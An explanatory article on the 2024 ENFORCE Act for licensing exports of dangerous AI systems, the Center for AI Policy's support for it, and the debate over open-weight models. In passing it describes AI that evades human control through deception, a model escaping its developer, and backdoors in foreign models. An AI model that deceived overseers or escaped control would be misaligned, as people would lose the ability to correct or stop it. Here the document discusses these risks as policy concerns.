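# The Center for AI Policy and the ENFORCE Act on AI exports

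## What the ENFORCE Act would have changed

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have let the Commerce Department require Americans to get a license before exporting dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems or helping foreigners build them. Its full name was the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (H.R. 8315, 2024). Rep. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on May 8, 2024, with Republican John Moolenaar of Michigan and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Susan Wild of Pennsylvania. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress on catastrophic risks from AI, supported it. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3 later that month, but it expired at the end of that Congress without becoming law.

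The bill had five short sections. All except the title section would have amended older statutes, so their effect depends on what those statutes already allowed.

### Export licenses and AI in May 2024

An export license is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licenses for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its powers.

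The Institute for Law & AI explains the export control system in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items, which can include software and data. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must first apply for a license. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it.

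Other license requirements depend on the buyer or the purpose. Exporters need a license to ship to companies and people on BIS's Entity List. They also need one for items they know will go into missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The US-person controls govern what American people and companies may do anywhere in the world, even if they ship nothing. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a planned transaction needs a license.

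By 2024 BIS had used these tools to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, but it had done very little about AI models. The control list included only one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to analyze geospatial images. According to a Reuters story that Asharq Al-Awsat ran in May 2024, nothing stopped Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic from selling their closed models, whose software they keep private, to almost anyone in the world.

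The bill's sponsors argued that existing law was inadequate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its summary of the bill that BIS could stop chip exports but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems. McCaul made the same contrast between hardware and software in the committee's press release, *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, and promised to "close those loopholes." Moolenaar spoke of keeping American innovations from adversaries. Krishnamoorthi made the legal point more strongly than McCaul, saying that current law did not give national security officials the authority to keep the Chinese military, or companies under the Communist Party's direct control, from acquiring AI that could aid cyberattacks.

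Lawyers outside Congress were less sure that the gap was so wide. ECRA already directs Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and, under the U.S. Code, to control their export, including by notifying companies individually. The law firm Fenwick cited this power in *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024) and called the gap "perceived." Johnson, Galan and colleagues (2024), of the law firm Snell & Wilmer, wrote in *The ENFORCE Act* that BIS "arguably lacks" authority to regulate AI systems. Commerce was meanwhile considering a rule on closed models, according to the same Reuters story, which suggests it did not think such a rule was plainly unlawful. Still, administration officials contributed to the bill, which aimed to protect future AI export rules from legal challenge, according to Reuters' *US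 lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024).

### The obstacle for published models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's outputs, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Two rules made exports of open-weight models harder for BIS to control.

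The first is a regulation, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which excludes software and technology from the export rules once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough. The government can rewrite this regulation without Congress. The regulation already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun.

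The second is a statute, which BIS cannot rewrite. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, gives the president emergency powers over foreign transactions. In 1988 Congress added an exemption, the "Berman Amendment," whose history a federal appeals court recounted in *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc*. The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, denies the president any power to regulate exports of "information or informational materials," whether commercial or not and in whatever format. Its examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Section 1754(b) of ECRA, also in the U.S. Code, bars the government from using its ECRA powers on any item that the IEEPA exemption protects.

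The exemption once had a substantial exception for material controlled under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, or under section 6 where the controls served nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. In 2018 Congress repealed both sections in the law that created ECRA but left IEEPA's wording unchanged, so the exception still refers to the repealed sections.

Model weights may not count as "informational materials." The list of examples, which Congress last rewrote in 1994, does not mention software. But a company challenging a rule on published weights would have had a respectable case, and Reuters described the exemption as a roadblock to regulating open-source AI.

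### Which systems the bill covered

Section 2 of the bill defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any software or hardware implementation of AI, "including artificial intelligence model weights" and any associated numerical parameters. Under this definition, a file of weights would have counted as an AI system even without the program that runs it.

The license powers applied to a smaller class, the "covered artificial intelligence system." From the day of enactment until Commerce wrote its own definition, an interim one would apply. A system fell under it if it performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy. The bill gave three examples:

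- substantially lowering the barrier for experts or non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or other weapons of mass destruction;
- enabling offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

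The words "such as" introduce the list, so other dangerous capabilities could also qualify.

The definition was wider than the examples suggest in three ways. It covered a system that "could foreseeably be modified" to have such capabilities, even if the finished system lacked them. It applied even if the developer had built in safeguards to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. And it covered systems that "can reasonably be expected" to have them, for instance because they resemble or perform as well as models in which such capabilities emerged unexpectedly, even if no one had yet shown that the systems were dangerous.

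Much of this wording came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which defined a "dual-use foundation model." The trade association SIIA (2024) pointed this out in a letter to the committee. The bill did not copy the order's wording exactly, however.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | ENFORCE Act, interim definition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Trained on broad data and applicable in many contexts | Any AI system |
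| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters | No minimum |
| Modification | "could be easily modified" | "could foreseeably be modified" |
| Risks that count | Security, national economic security, public health or safety | National security and foreign policy |
| Weapons | Lower barrier for non-experts | Lower barrier for experts or non-experts |
| Cyber operations | "powerful offensive" operations | "offensive" operations |
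| Evasion of human control | Deception or obfuscation | Same wording |
| Built-in safeguards | Make no difference | Make no difference |
| Consequence | Developers report to Commerce | Commerce may require a license |

The bill covered fewer kinds of harm than the order, leaving out harm to economic security and public health, but it was broader in almost every other respect. The order would exclude a small model that only designs proteins because it is too small and too specialized, but the bill could cover it if it made a trained biologist markedly better at building a pathogen. The bill also replaced "easily" with "foreseeably," which could include modifications that are predictable but take skill and money. It kept the order's third example unchanged, although the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, described the risk behind it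 as "as-yet speculative."

The bill then gave Commerce 365 days to issue a final definition by regulation, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and required it to update the definition as necessary. The bill gave little direction on the content, telling Commerce to consider "technical and non-technical factors," including those that would best promote national security. Commerce could have dropped the three examples or added a threshold for size or computing power. If it missed the deadline, the interim definition would have stayed in force.

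The bill's definition of a covered system has no cutoff date, so a model already on the market would have been covered if it met the test. This conflicts with the sponsors' account in the committee's press release, which said the bill gave BIS no authority over existing systems. The sponsors may have meant that no model available in May 2024 was dangerous enough to qualify, but the bill left that judgment to Commerce.

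### Two new powers, both optional

Section 3 dealt with the activities of "US persons", which Johnson and colleagues explain include citizens, permanent residents, refugees, asylees, and American companies with their foreign branches. ECRA already required the president to control what US persons do in connection with a short list in the U.S. Code that includes nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The bill added that the president "may control" their activities relating to specific covered AI systems and to the emerging and foundational technologies that the government identifies under ECRA.

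The committee's summary gave two examples. BIS could have required leading American AI companies to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. It could also have acted when American researchers took jobs in Chinese laboratories developing AI capable of producing bioweapons or hacking US infrastructure. This would have extended the existing rules on US persons, which covered support for weapons programs, for some countries' military intelligence and for certain chip production in China.

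Section 4 would have let the president require a US person, "wherever located," to obtain a Commerce license for two things. The first was the export, reexport or in-country transfer of a covered AI system, "including items that are not subject to control" under ECRA. The second was any activity that may support the design, development, production, use or maintenance of such a system, or the performance of services relating to it. Read literally, the second clause requires no foreign connection, so it would cover an engineer in California who improves a covered model for an American employer. A court would have had reason to read the clause more narrowly because the surrounding statute is about exports, and the committee later narrowed the text.

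The drafters copied most of this language from ECRA's existing provision on weapons, but where that provision says the president "shall" require a license for nuclear devices, missiles and similar items, the bill used "may" for AI. The committee's summary said that the bill gave BIS authority "without requiring BIS to do so," and Wild called it "discretionary authority." The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, an article supporting the bill, also emphasized that the bill itself imposed no new controls. No company would have needed a new license on the day of enactment, and the bill's only firm instruction on AI was to write the definition.

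The ENFORCE Act would have put the new power in the same subsection as the weapons provision. ECRA lets Commerce announce license requirements for activities under that subsection either by regulation or by individual notice, so BIS could have begun by sending a letter to one company.

### The repair to IEEPA

Section 5, a single sentence, replaced IEEPA's references to the Export Administration Act of 1979 with "section 1754 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018". The committee presented this as an update to an outdated cross-reference, which was partly true.

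Under the change, the exemption for informational materials would no longer have protected exports that the government controls under section 1754. Section 4 of the bill placed the new license power over AI in section 1754, so the exemption would not have covered AI exports controlled under that power. The old exception to the exemption also covered some controls only where they served nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. The new exception had no such limit and applied to all controls under section 1754, including those unrelated to AI.

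The bill would not have changed section 1754(b), which bars ECRA controls on anything IEEPA protects. This would have created a circular conflict, with ECRA yielding to the IEEPA exemption and the exemption yielding to ECRA. A litigant could have raised the conflict, but a court would probably have resolved it in the government's favor, because section 5 would otherwise have had no effect.

### Example 1: a company sells closed weights to a Chinese firm

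An American company has trained a closed model that gives substantial help with designing biological weapons. The version it offers to the public refuses such requests. The company agrees to sell a copy of the weights to a commercial AI firm in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List.

Under the May 2024 rules, the company needed no license unless it knew of a weapons or military use. The bill clearly counts the weights as an AI system and the model as a covered one, regardless of what the public version refuses to do. The sale would still have been legal until BIS used its power, either by issuing a rule or by sending the company a letter.

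If BIS required a license, the bill gave no test for granting it. ECRA requires Commerce to refuse a license for activities that would make a material contribution to the weapons it lists, and the bill did not extend that requirement to AI. BIS would have had to decide whether to refuse all Chinese buyers or only some, and how to treat buyers in allied countries. It would also have had to decide how to treat companies that keep their model weights in the United States and sell access over the internet. The bill did not mention such companies, though its clause on "services" might have covered them.

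Later events suggest that BIS could have stopped this sale without the Act. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list under existing law. The law firm HSF Kramer recounts in *License to model* (2026) that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on June 30. An essay in the Harvard Law Review reports that Commerce relied in part on ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), called the legal authority "plausible." Anthropic negotiated and did not sue, so it never tested that authority in court. For the sale of closed weights, then, the Act would mainly have made explicit a power that BIS could already plausibly claim.

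### Example 2: a company posts comparable weights online

A second company has a model with the same capabilities and puts the weights on a public website, free to anyone.

This model is also a covered system, because the definition does not depend on how a developer releases a model. The two legal obstacles look much weaker too. The license power extended to items outside ECRA's controls, which would have helped BIS overcome the rule on published software, and section 5 withdrew the IEEPA exemption. The bill would have changed the law most here, and this change became the center of the dispute over open-weight models.

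How BIS would have used the power is much less certain. The bill does not mention publication, so BIS would have had to decide whether uploading a model to a public website is an export. It would probably also have had to amend its rule on published software, as it had for encryption and gun files. It could not have approved some countries and refused others, as it does with chips, because a public download is available in every country. Any license requirement would therefore in practice have decided whether the company could publish the model at all. BIS could also have chosen not to control such models. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the bureau's January 2025 rule did not control weights that are freely available to the public.

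Congress could not have removed the constitutional question by amending IEEPA. The ACLU's *ENFORCE Act Letter* (2024) cited *Junger v. Daley*, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The letter acknowledged a "robust debate" over whether that protection extends to other parts of an AI model.

Timing would also have been a problem, because Section 4 bound only US persons, and foreign users can copy public weights and pass them on without any American taking part. The lawyer Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. To stop this release, BIS would have had to act before the upload, when much of what it knew about the model would have come from the developer.

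## The Center for AI Policy's support and its reasons

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass laws against catastrophic risks from AI. It was a 501(c)(4) organization, a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* shows that CAIP's registered purpose was to "support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." CAIP said it met about once a quarter with most of the congressional staff responsible for AI policy and found that many of them had never heard that AI could pose such risks.

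CAIP's main goal was to regulate how American companies develop AI. On April 9, 2024, a month before McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act, CAIP published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required companies to develop advanced AI safely. A new version in April 2025 set out testing requirements. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. CAIP responded that Congress would now have to explicitly grant an AI safety regulator its powers.

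### The public record of CAIP's support

CAIP does not appear to have published its reasons for supporting the ENFORCE Act. None of the titles or descriptions in its press listing (31 entries, December 2023 to February 2025) or its policy listing (18 entries, October 2023 to January 2025) mentions the bill. The group issued statements readily, including on a presidential debate and a Nobel Prize, but its only listed statement between the bill's introduction on May 8 and the committee vote on May 22 criticized the Senate's "AI roadmap," a set of recommendations from a bipartisan group of senators. The Future of Life Institute, which also works on catastrophic risk, called for passage of the ENFORCE Act "with clarifications" in its own response to the roadmap.

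The bill's known backers did not name CAIP either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee quoted only members of Congress when it announced the bill. In September 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024) urged both chambers to pass the bill. People from five organizations signed the letter, but CAIP did not.

There is little public evidence that CAIP supported the bill, and its motives can only be inferred. CAIP may have given its support privately, since its endorsements page offered congressional offices confidential comments on draft legislation as well as public endorsements.

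That page names eight bills. Seven appear because their sponsors had published CAIP's endorsement, and the eighth is a Senate bill that CAIP "strongly" endorsed. The ENFORCE Act is not among them, although the CREATE AI Act, which McCaul co-led, is. The absence is weak evidence, since CAIP has put its public endorsements at about a dozen and the page omits some bills it favored, such as the Future of AI Innovation Act, which CAIP welcomed in April 2024 and lobbied for that autumn.

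### How much the bill mattered to CAIP

CAIP had a good opportunity to promote the ENFORCE Act in November 2024, when it organized a letter to the leaders of both chambers, which SIIA posted as *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (SIIA, 2024). CAIP counted twelve organizations behind the letter, though the posted copy shows eleven. The signatories asked Congress to finish work on AI bills that committees had already approved, and named five. They did not include the ENFORCE Act, though its committee had approved it six months earlier. They sent copies to four committees, but not to McCaul's. The letter mentioned export controls once, when it listed problems for the next Congress and included how to stop China from evading the controls by smuggling chips or renting chips in American data centers.

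The omission does not prove that CAIP was indifferent to the bill. A joint letter can include only what every signatory accepts, and one signatory, SIIA, had concerns about how the bill defined dangerous AI. Still, CAIP promoted several other bills far more visibly.

| Bill | Main purpose | CAIP's public support |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Computing power for AI researchers | Endorsement; November 2024 letter |
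| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Long-term support for federal work on AI standards | Endorsement; September 2024 statement; November 2024 letter |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate counterpart of the bill above | April 2024 statement; November 2024 letter |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Standards for screening buyers of synthetic DNA | Endorsement; September 2024 statement |
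| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | A federal office to oversee frontier AI | Endorsement; December 2024 statement |
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety rules for developers of advanced AI | Letter to the governor; statement condemning his veto |
| ENFORCE Act | Export licenses for dangerous AI systems | None in its press or policy listings |

On the DNA bill, CAIP also argued in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that screening standards would help keep terrorists and criminals from buying AI-designed DNA.

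CAIP's plan for the rest of the 2024 session also left out export controls. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), published two months after the committee vote, called for cybersecurity standards across the American AI industry, emergency preparedness for AI threats, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. CAIP presented these as short measures that could win broad agreement in an election year, though the ENFORCE Act was also short and had just won broad agreement in committee. According to CAIP's list of its work, its 2025 plan kept cybersecurity and whistleblower protection but replaced emergency preparedness with safety planning by frontier developers.

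In October 2024 CAIP also endorsed candidates for Congress after surveying notable races. One was Rep. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had cosponsored the ENFORCE Act. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists twelve sponsors for the bill. There is no evidence that the bill influenced CAIP's choice.

### CAIP's comments to the Commerce Department

CAIP was working on closely related questions before the bill appeared. It sent the Commerce Department comments on export controls for AI chips in February 2024, on open-weight models in March, and on proposed rules for cloud computing on May 1, a week before McCaul introduced the bill. The proposed rules would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those training powerful models. CAIP described its comment on the rules as recommendations for improving US cloud security.

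Each of these comments concerned a different way for a foreign laboratory to obtain advanced AI: buying chips, renting them through the cloud or downloading a published model. The ENFORCE Act would have covered the purchase of a finished model and could also have covered downloads. CAIP's interest in the bill is unsurprising given its interest in the other three routes, but its short descriptions of the comments do not show whether it wanted exports of AI models to require licenses.

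In an October 2024 comment, CAIP supported a BIS proposal to require developers of the most advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report regularly to the government. It also urged Congress to authorize the requirement explicitly. The sponsors of the ENFORCE Act had similarly argued that BIS needed clear authority from Congress over export licenses. After the *Chevron* ruling, an agency's use of an old statute to regulate a new technology was easier to challenge in court, so a group that wanted Commerce to oversee AI had good reason to favor new legislation.

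The two powers would have worked differently, though. Under a reporting requirement, companies tell the government what they are building in the United States, whether or not they plan to export it, while a license requirement applies when a company proposes a particular transfer.

### Export controls on open-weight models

CAIP's most detailed published work on export controls for AI models appeared in February 2025, nine months after the committee vote. *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*, by Claudia Wilson of CAIP and Emmie Hine of the Yale Digital Ethics Center, compared four policies for open-source AI, meaning models that developers release openly. Wilson and Hine (2025) judged each policy partly by its effect on the benefits that supporters claim for open models: transparency, faster progress and a wider distribution of power. They also considered Chinese misuse of American models, hidden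 "backdoors" in foreign models, and the influence a country gains when others build on its technology.

One of the four policies would broadly restrict exports of open models to China. Wilson and Hine concluded that blanket controls would probably be "counterproductive." Developers would have to check the identity of every user, which would disrupt the many people who adapt open models for specific tasks. China would probably find ways around the controls, and other countries might turn away from American models that had become harder to use. Americans could still misuse the models.

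Their argument also depended on marginal risk, meaning the extra danger from releasing one more model when similar ones may already be available. This risk could be small for China, because its companies can use existing open models and may be able to copy the abilities of closed American ones by training on their outputs, as many suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. Wilson and Hine noted that the marginal risk from other actors could still be significant. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a March 2025 opinion article that CAIP lists among its own work, added that smaller and non-state groups may depend more on open models than China does. If so, controls aimed at China restrict a country that has other options and may miss the groups that rely more on open models.

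Wilson and Hine preferred that developers assess each model's risks before releasing it and that independent experts check the assessment. A developer might publish most models freely but ask academics for an institutional email address before giving them full access to a model for chemistry and biology. This would limit misuse at home as well as abroad.

The ENFORCE Act was narrower than the blanket policy that they rejected. It applied only to systems with dangerous capabilities, and it would have let BIS control one model at a time. The *Just Security* article discussed a much broader bill from Senator Josh Hawley, which would have banned all exports of AI models to China and all imports of Chinese ones. In markup remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul also promised that his bill would let BIS control closed systems without "affecting open-source models." If BIS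 had followed McCaul's account, CAIP's support for the bill in 2024 would have been consistent with its 2025 report.

But the bill as introduced did not contain McCaul's limit, and it removed legal obstacles to controlling published weights. If BIS had imposed such controls, several of Wilson and Hine's objections would have applied. The interim definition did not expressly require BIS to consider whether foreign users already had an equivalent model, so BIS could have restricted an American model that added little risk. Their objection about domestic misuse would have been weaker, because if BIS had stopped publication by refusing a license, Americans would not have had access to the weights either.

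The report is an imperfect guide to CAIP's views in May 2024 because Wilson and Hine wrote it after DeepSeek released highly capable open models in December 2024 and January 2025. Those releases strengthened the case that controls on American models would not keep such capabilities from China.

### Whether export controls served CAIP's aims

The bill's examples of dangerous AI, from weapons of mass destruction to the evasion of human control, matched CAIP's concerns well. The November 2024 letter that CAIP organized warned of hacking, terrorism, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents." Few export control bills would include a definition that covered so many of these concerns. Commerce was to write a permanent definition, which a later regulator of domestic AI could also have used.

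Licensing could reduce some catastrophic risks directly. Each additional holder of a dangerous model's weights might misuse them, remove the model's safeguards or lose the weights to thieves. Refusing a sale to a careless foreign buyer would make Americans safer even if that buyer had no connection to the Chinese military.

But the bill would have done little about the same model if it were sold only in the United States. Suppose the company in the first example turns down its buyer in Shanghai and instead sells its model to American customers without testing it for dangerous behavior. It exports nothing, so on an ordinary reading of the bill it needs no license. If the model's safeguards fail and an American customer uses it to design a pathogen, the harm could be just as great. If the model escapes its developer's control, its customers' nationality hardly matters. A license requirement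 also would not stop a thief from copying the weights, but the cybersecurity standards in CAIP's 2024 plan might.

Read literally, Section 4 covered work done entirely inside the United States. Only that reading would have given the Commerce Department something like the domestic licensing power that safety advocates wanted, but the sponsors presented the bill as an export measure.

CAIP and McCaul also viewed competition with China differently. In his markup remarks, McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and said it would decide whether America remained the leading superpower. Wilson and Hine warned that a preoccupation with global power could feed an arms race in which countries neglect safety. People with either view can support the same license rule, but they are likely to disagree when a safety requirement threatens to slow American companies.

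In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, called the bill the first federal one to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (Center for AI Policy, 2024). The ENFORCE Act had been introduced seven months earlier, so Green-Lowe evidently did not think it provided such oversight.

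CAIP also backed bills that fell short of its goals. Its endorsements page acknowledged that Congress was far from fully protecting Americans but added that "every step forward is valuable." CAIP endorsed the CREATE AI Act, for example, which would have given researchers computing power but placed no limits on dangerous models. It could likewise have supported the ENFORCE Act as a partial measure while continuing to seek domestic regulation.

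## Arguments for and against the bill in 2024

The ENFORCE Act's main critics were four civil liberties groups and a software trade association. In the week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill, they sent two letters, both addressed to McCaul and Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat. FastDemocracy's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists Meeks among the bill's cosponsors. The fullest defenses came in August and September, when think tanks and advocacy groups were urging Congress to pass the bill. In Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024), an unnamed source who had talked to officials and businesses said AI companies had no common position.

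### Whether the bill threatened open-weight models

On May 21 the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote that the bill would let the Commerce Department "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. People abroad can download a model from a public website, so the groups reasoned that posting one is an export, which Commerce could refuse to license.

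They doubted that the existing exemption for published software would help. It applies only if the developer places no restrictions on redistributing the software, and some developers release models for research only or forbid harmful uses. Others let outsiders query a model over the internet but don't release the weights. Researchers can learn from all these arrangements, but none clearly counts as publication.

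The groups tied this access to civil rights because researchers and journalists use open models to check how AI systems affect different demographic groups. They also credited openly released tools, such as the programming framework PyTorch, with much of the field's progress. They wanted language in the bill or the committee's report on it directing BIS to make sure the exemption covered open AI systems, but they did not ask the committee to reject the bill.

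McCaul gave his assurance about open-source models the next day, in markup remarks that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published. The bill's original text, *ENFORCE Act* (2024) in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, does not support that assurance. It never distinguishes open models from closed ones, and it allows license requirements for items "not subject to control" under ECRA, a description that fits published software well.

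The IEEPA amendment also suggests that the bill was meant to cover open models. A company selling private weights might have claimed the exemption for informational materials, but the claim is more natural for a file that anyone can download. Reuters reported the day after the bill's introduction that it would remove obstacles to regulating the export of open-source models. The story also cited a Beijing laboratory's statement that Chinese developers had built most of the country's models using Meta's open-weight Llama models. A bill that exempted open models would have let this practice continue.

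In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, McCaul responded that the ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands." Llama's weights were public, so the bill could have helped in such a case only if it let BIS control open-weight models.

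On September 18, 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation published a coalition letter supporting the bill. The signatories, who described themselves as supporters of open-source AI, called the critics' concern "unfounded." They wrote that BIS already exempts open-source technology and does not treat publication as an export.

That was a fair account of the rules in force, but BIS can rewrite those rules, and the bill would have let the government require licenses for items the rules didn't cover. Johnson and colleagues, lawyers at Snell & Wilmer, read the bill as covering exports "even if not typically controlled under the current regulations."

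The signatories also conceded part of the critics' case by favoring a distinction between "publicly available" models and "certain licensed advanced open-source models." This suggests that they expected BIS to control some models that developers release with conditions. The civil liberties groups had warned that the exemption might not protect such models.

The coalition also argued that nobody would specialize open-source systems for work on bioweapons or hypersonic missiles. But the bill's definition included models that someone "could foreseeably" modify to have dangerous capabilities, and anyone with a model's weights can modify it. A general-purpose open model could therefore meet the definition even if its developer never intended such a use.

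In City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute think tank, a supporter of the bill argued that fears for open-source AI were unwarranted because BIS's own rules forbade controls on it and no open model was yet dangerous enough to qualify for them. But the same article used Llama's freely available weights to illustrate the loopholes that the bill would close.

The author had a better argument in the bureau's record, since critics accuse BIS of being lax more often than overzealous. BIS did hold back in January 2025, when it applied its rule on model weights to closed models but not public ones, according to Reason. But the bureau chose that limit, and the ENFORCE Act would have left it free to choose differently.

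### The First Amendment argument

The civil liberties groups also doubted that restrictions on publishing AI would survive in court. They relied on *Junger v. Daley*, the ruling on source code, and noted that the bill covered whole AI systems, including their code. EFF had used this argument in the 1990s, when it challenged export controls on encryption software and, by its own account, helped establish the principle that "code is speech."

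If judges treated a license rule as a restriction on speech, the government would have to show that the danger was more than speculative and that the rule was narrowly tailored. The groups thought it might be unable to show either. They knew of no solid evidence that AI appreciably increased the risks from weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of human control. They also contrasted the bill with export controls on "technical data" about munitions, which courts have upheld and which cover only information needed to design, make or operate munitions.

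The free speech argument is harder to make for model weights than for source code. The groups' letter cited an April 2024 article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve only as instructions for a machine. If he is right, BIS could have avoided much of the constitutional problem by controlling weights but not source code. That would usually have been enough to stop a dangerous release, because source code alone does not reproduce a trained model.

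The objection about evidence also depended on timing, because the bill restricted nothing by itself. A court would have judged the evidence BIS had when it imposed a license requirement. Supporters largely agreed with critics about the models of 2024, and the coalition letter acknowledged that the American models Chinese firms had already used "may not yet pose a national security or economic threat." Its signatories wanted Congress to grant the power before more dangerous models arrived, while the civil liberties groups wanted proof of danger before the government restricted speech.

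Later events gave some support to the groups' concern that export rules can also affect Americans. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company blocked both models for all users, according to the Cato Institute. Both models were closed, so Anthropic could at least restore access later.

### How much the definition covered

The civil liberties groups objected that the bill's three dangerous capabilities were "merely examples," so the definition was not limited to any specific harms.

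*AI Export Controls*, a critique published in late 2024 by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warned that the definition could include civilian face recognition products. Airports, shops and banks use face recognition to identify people, but armed forces can also use it to track threats. The paper also warned that the clause on "technical similarity" to dangerous models could cover models still in development. Alondra Nelson, a former White House official who helped shape President Biden's AI policy, told Axios that it would become harder to draw a "bright line" between national security uses and others.

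In August the Foundation for American Innovation replied that the bill covered only the most advanced systems with clear national security implications. The September coalition added that BIS was well placed to consider threats case by case.

The bill's definition was limited to systems that perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk. Ordinary face recognition would probably not qualify, especially since courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it. But supporters described some limits that were not in the text. The bill was not restricted to the "most advanced" systems. The foundation also wrote that the controls would concern exports to "foreign entities of concern," but the bill covered exports to any country. These descriptions were predictions about how BIS would use its power, and Commerce could have changed the definition within a year.

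The American Action Forum suggested two ways to narrow such bills. Congress could limit controls to particular uses, such as drones and targeting systems, or control the underlying models and let companies sell applications abroad. A list of military uses would miss a general chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen. Controlling the underlying model would address that danger better, but would not settle which models are dangerous enough to control.

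### Whether licensing would help foreign rivals

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 members, asked the committee not to advance the bill. In its letter of May 16, SIIA acknowledged that the license power was optional but had "grave concerns" about creating it. It predicted that licensing would delay or restrict American releases, create an opening for foreign firms with weaker safety practices, and cause the United States to lose influence over international rules for AI.

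SIIA argued on technical grounds that AI systems are "constantly learning and adapting" and that engineers keep adjusting them, so a license for a fixed item suits them badly. It said this was one of the main reasons the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but not on models. SIIA added that experts had not yet agreed on how to measure the risks described in the bill.

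The argument that models change constantly is overstated. The weights of a model like Llama stay fixed until someone trains them further, so a license could cover a particular version. BIS would still have had to decide how much a company could alter a model before needing a new license. The lack of agreed tests was a more serious problem, because the bill's definition depended on what a system could do.

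SIIA wanted the reporting process under Biden's 2023 executive order to mature before Congress went further. Developers of powerful models were already reporting to Commerce, and SIIA wanted the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new government body, to assess those models with adequate funding. It also asked that the House Judiciary Committee review the bill, arguing that copyright protects AI models. Reporting and testing might have alerted officials to a dangerous model, but they would not have given BIS clearer authority to stop its sale. The process also depended on the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

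Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, told Axios he doubted that controls on closed models would help the United States gain an edge on China, because it would be hard to trace where the software went. He added that they would hurt companies like OpenAI and help open-source companies like Meta leap ahead. McCaul's assurance about open models would have built this imbalance into the policy. BIS could have removed it by controlling open models as well, but only by restricting publication, which the civil liberties groups feared.

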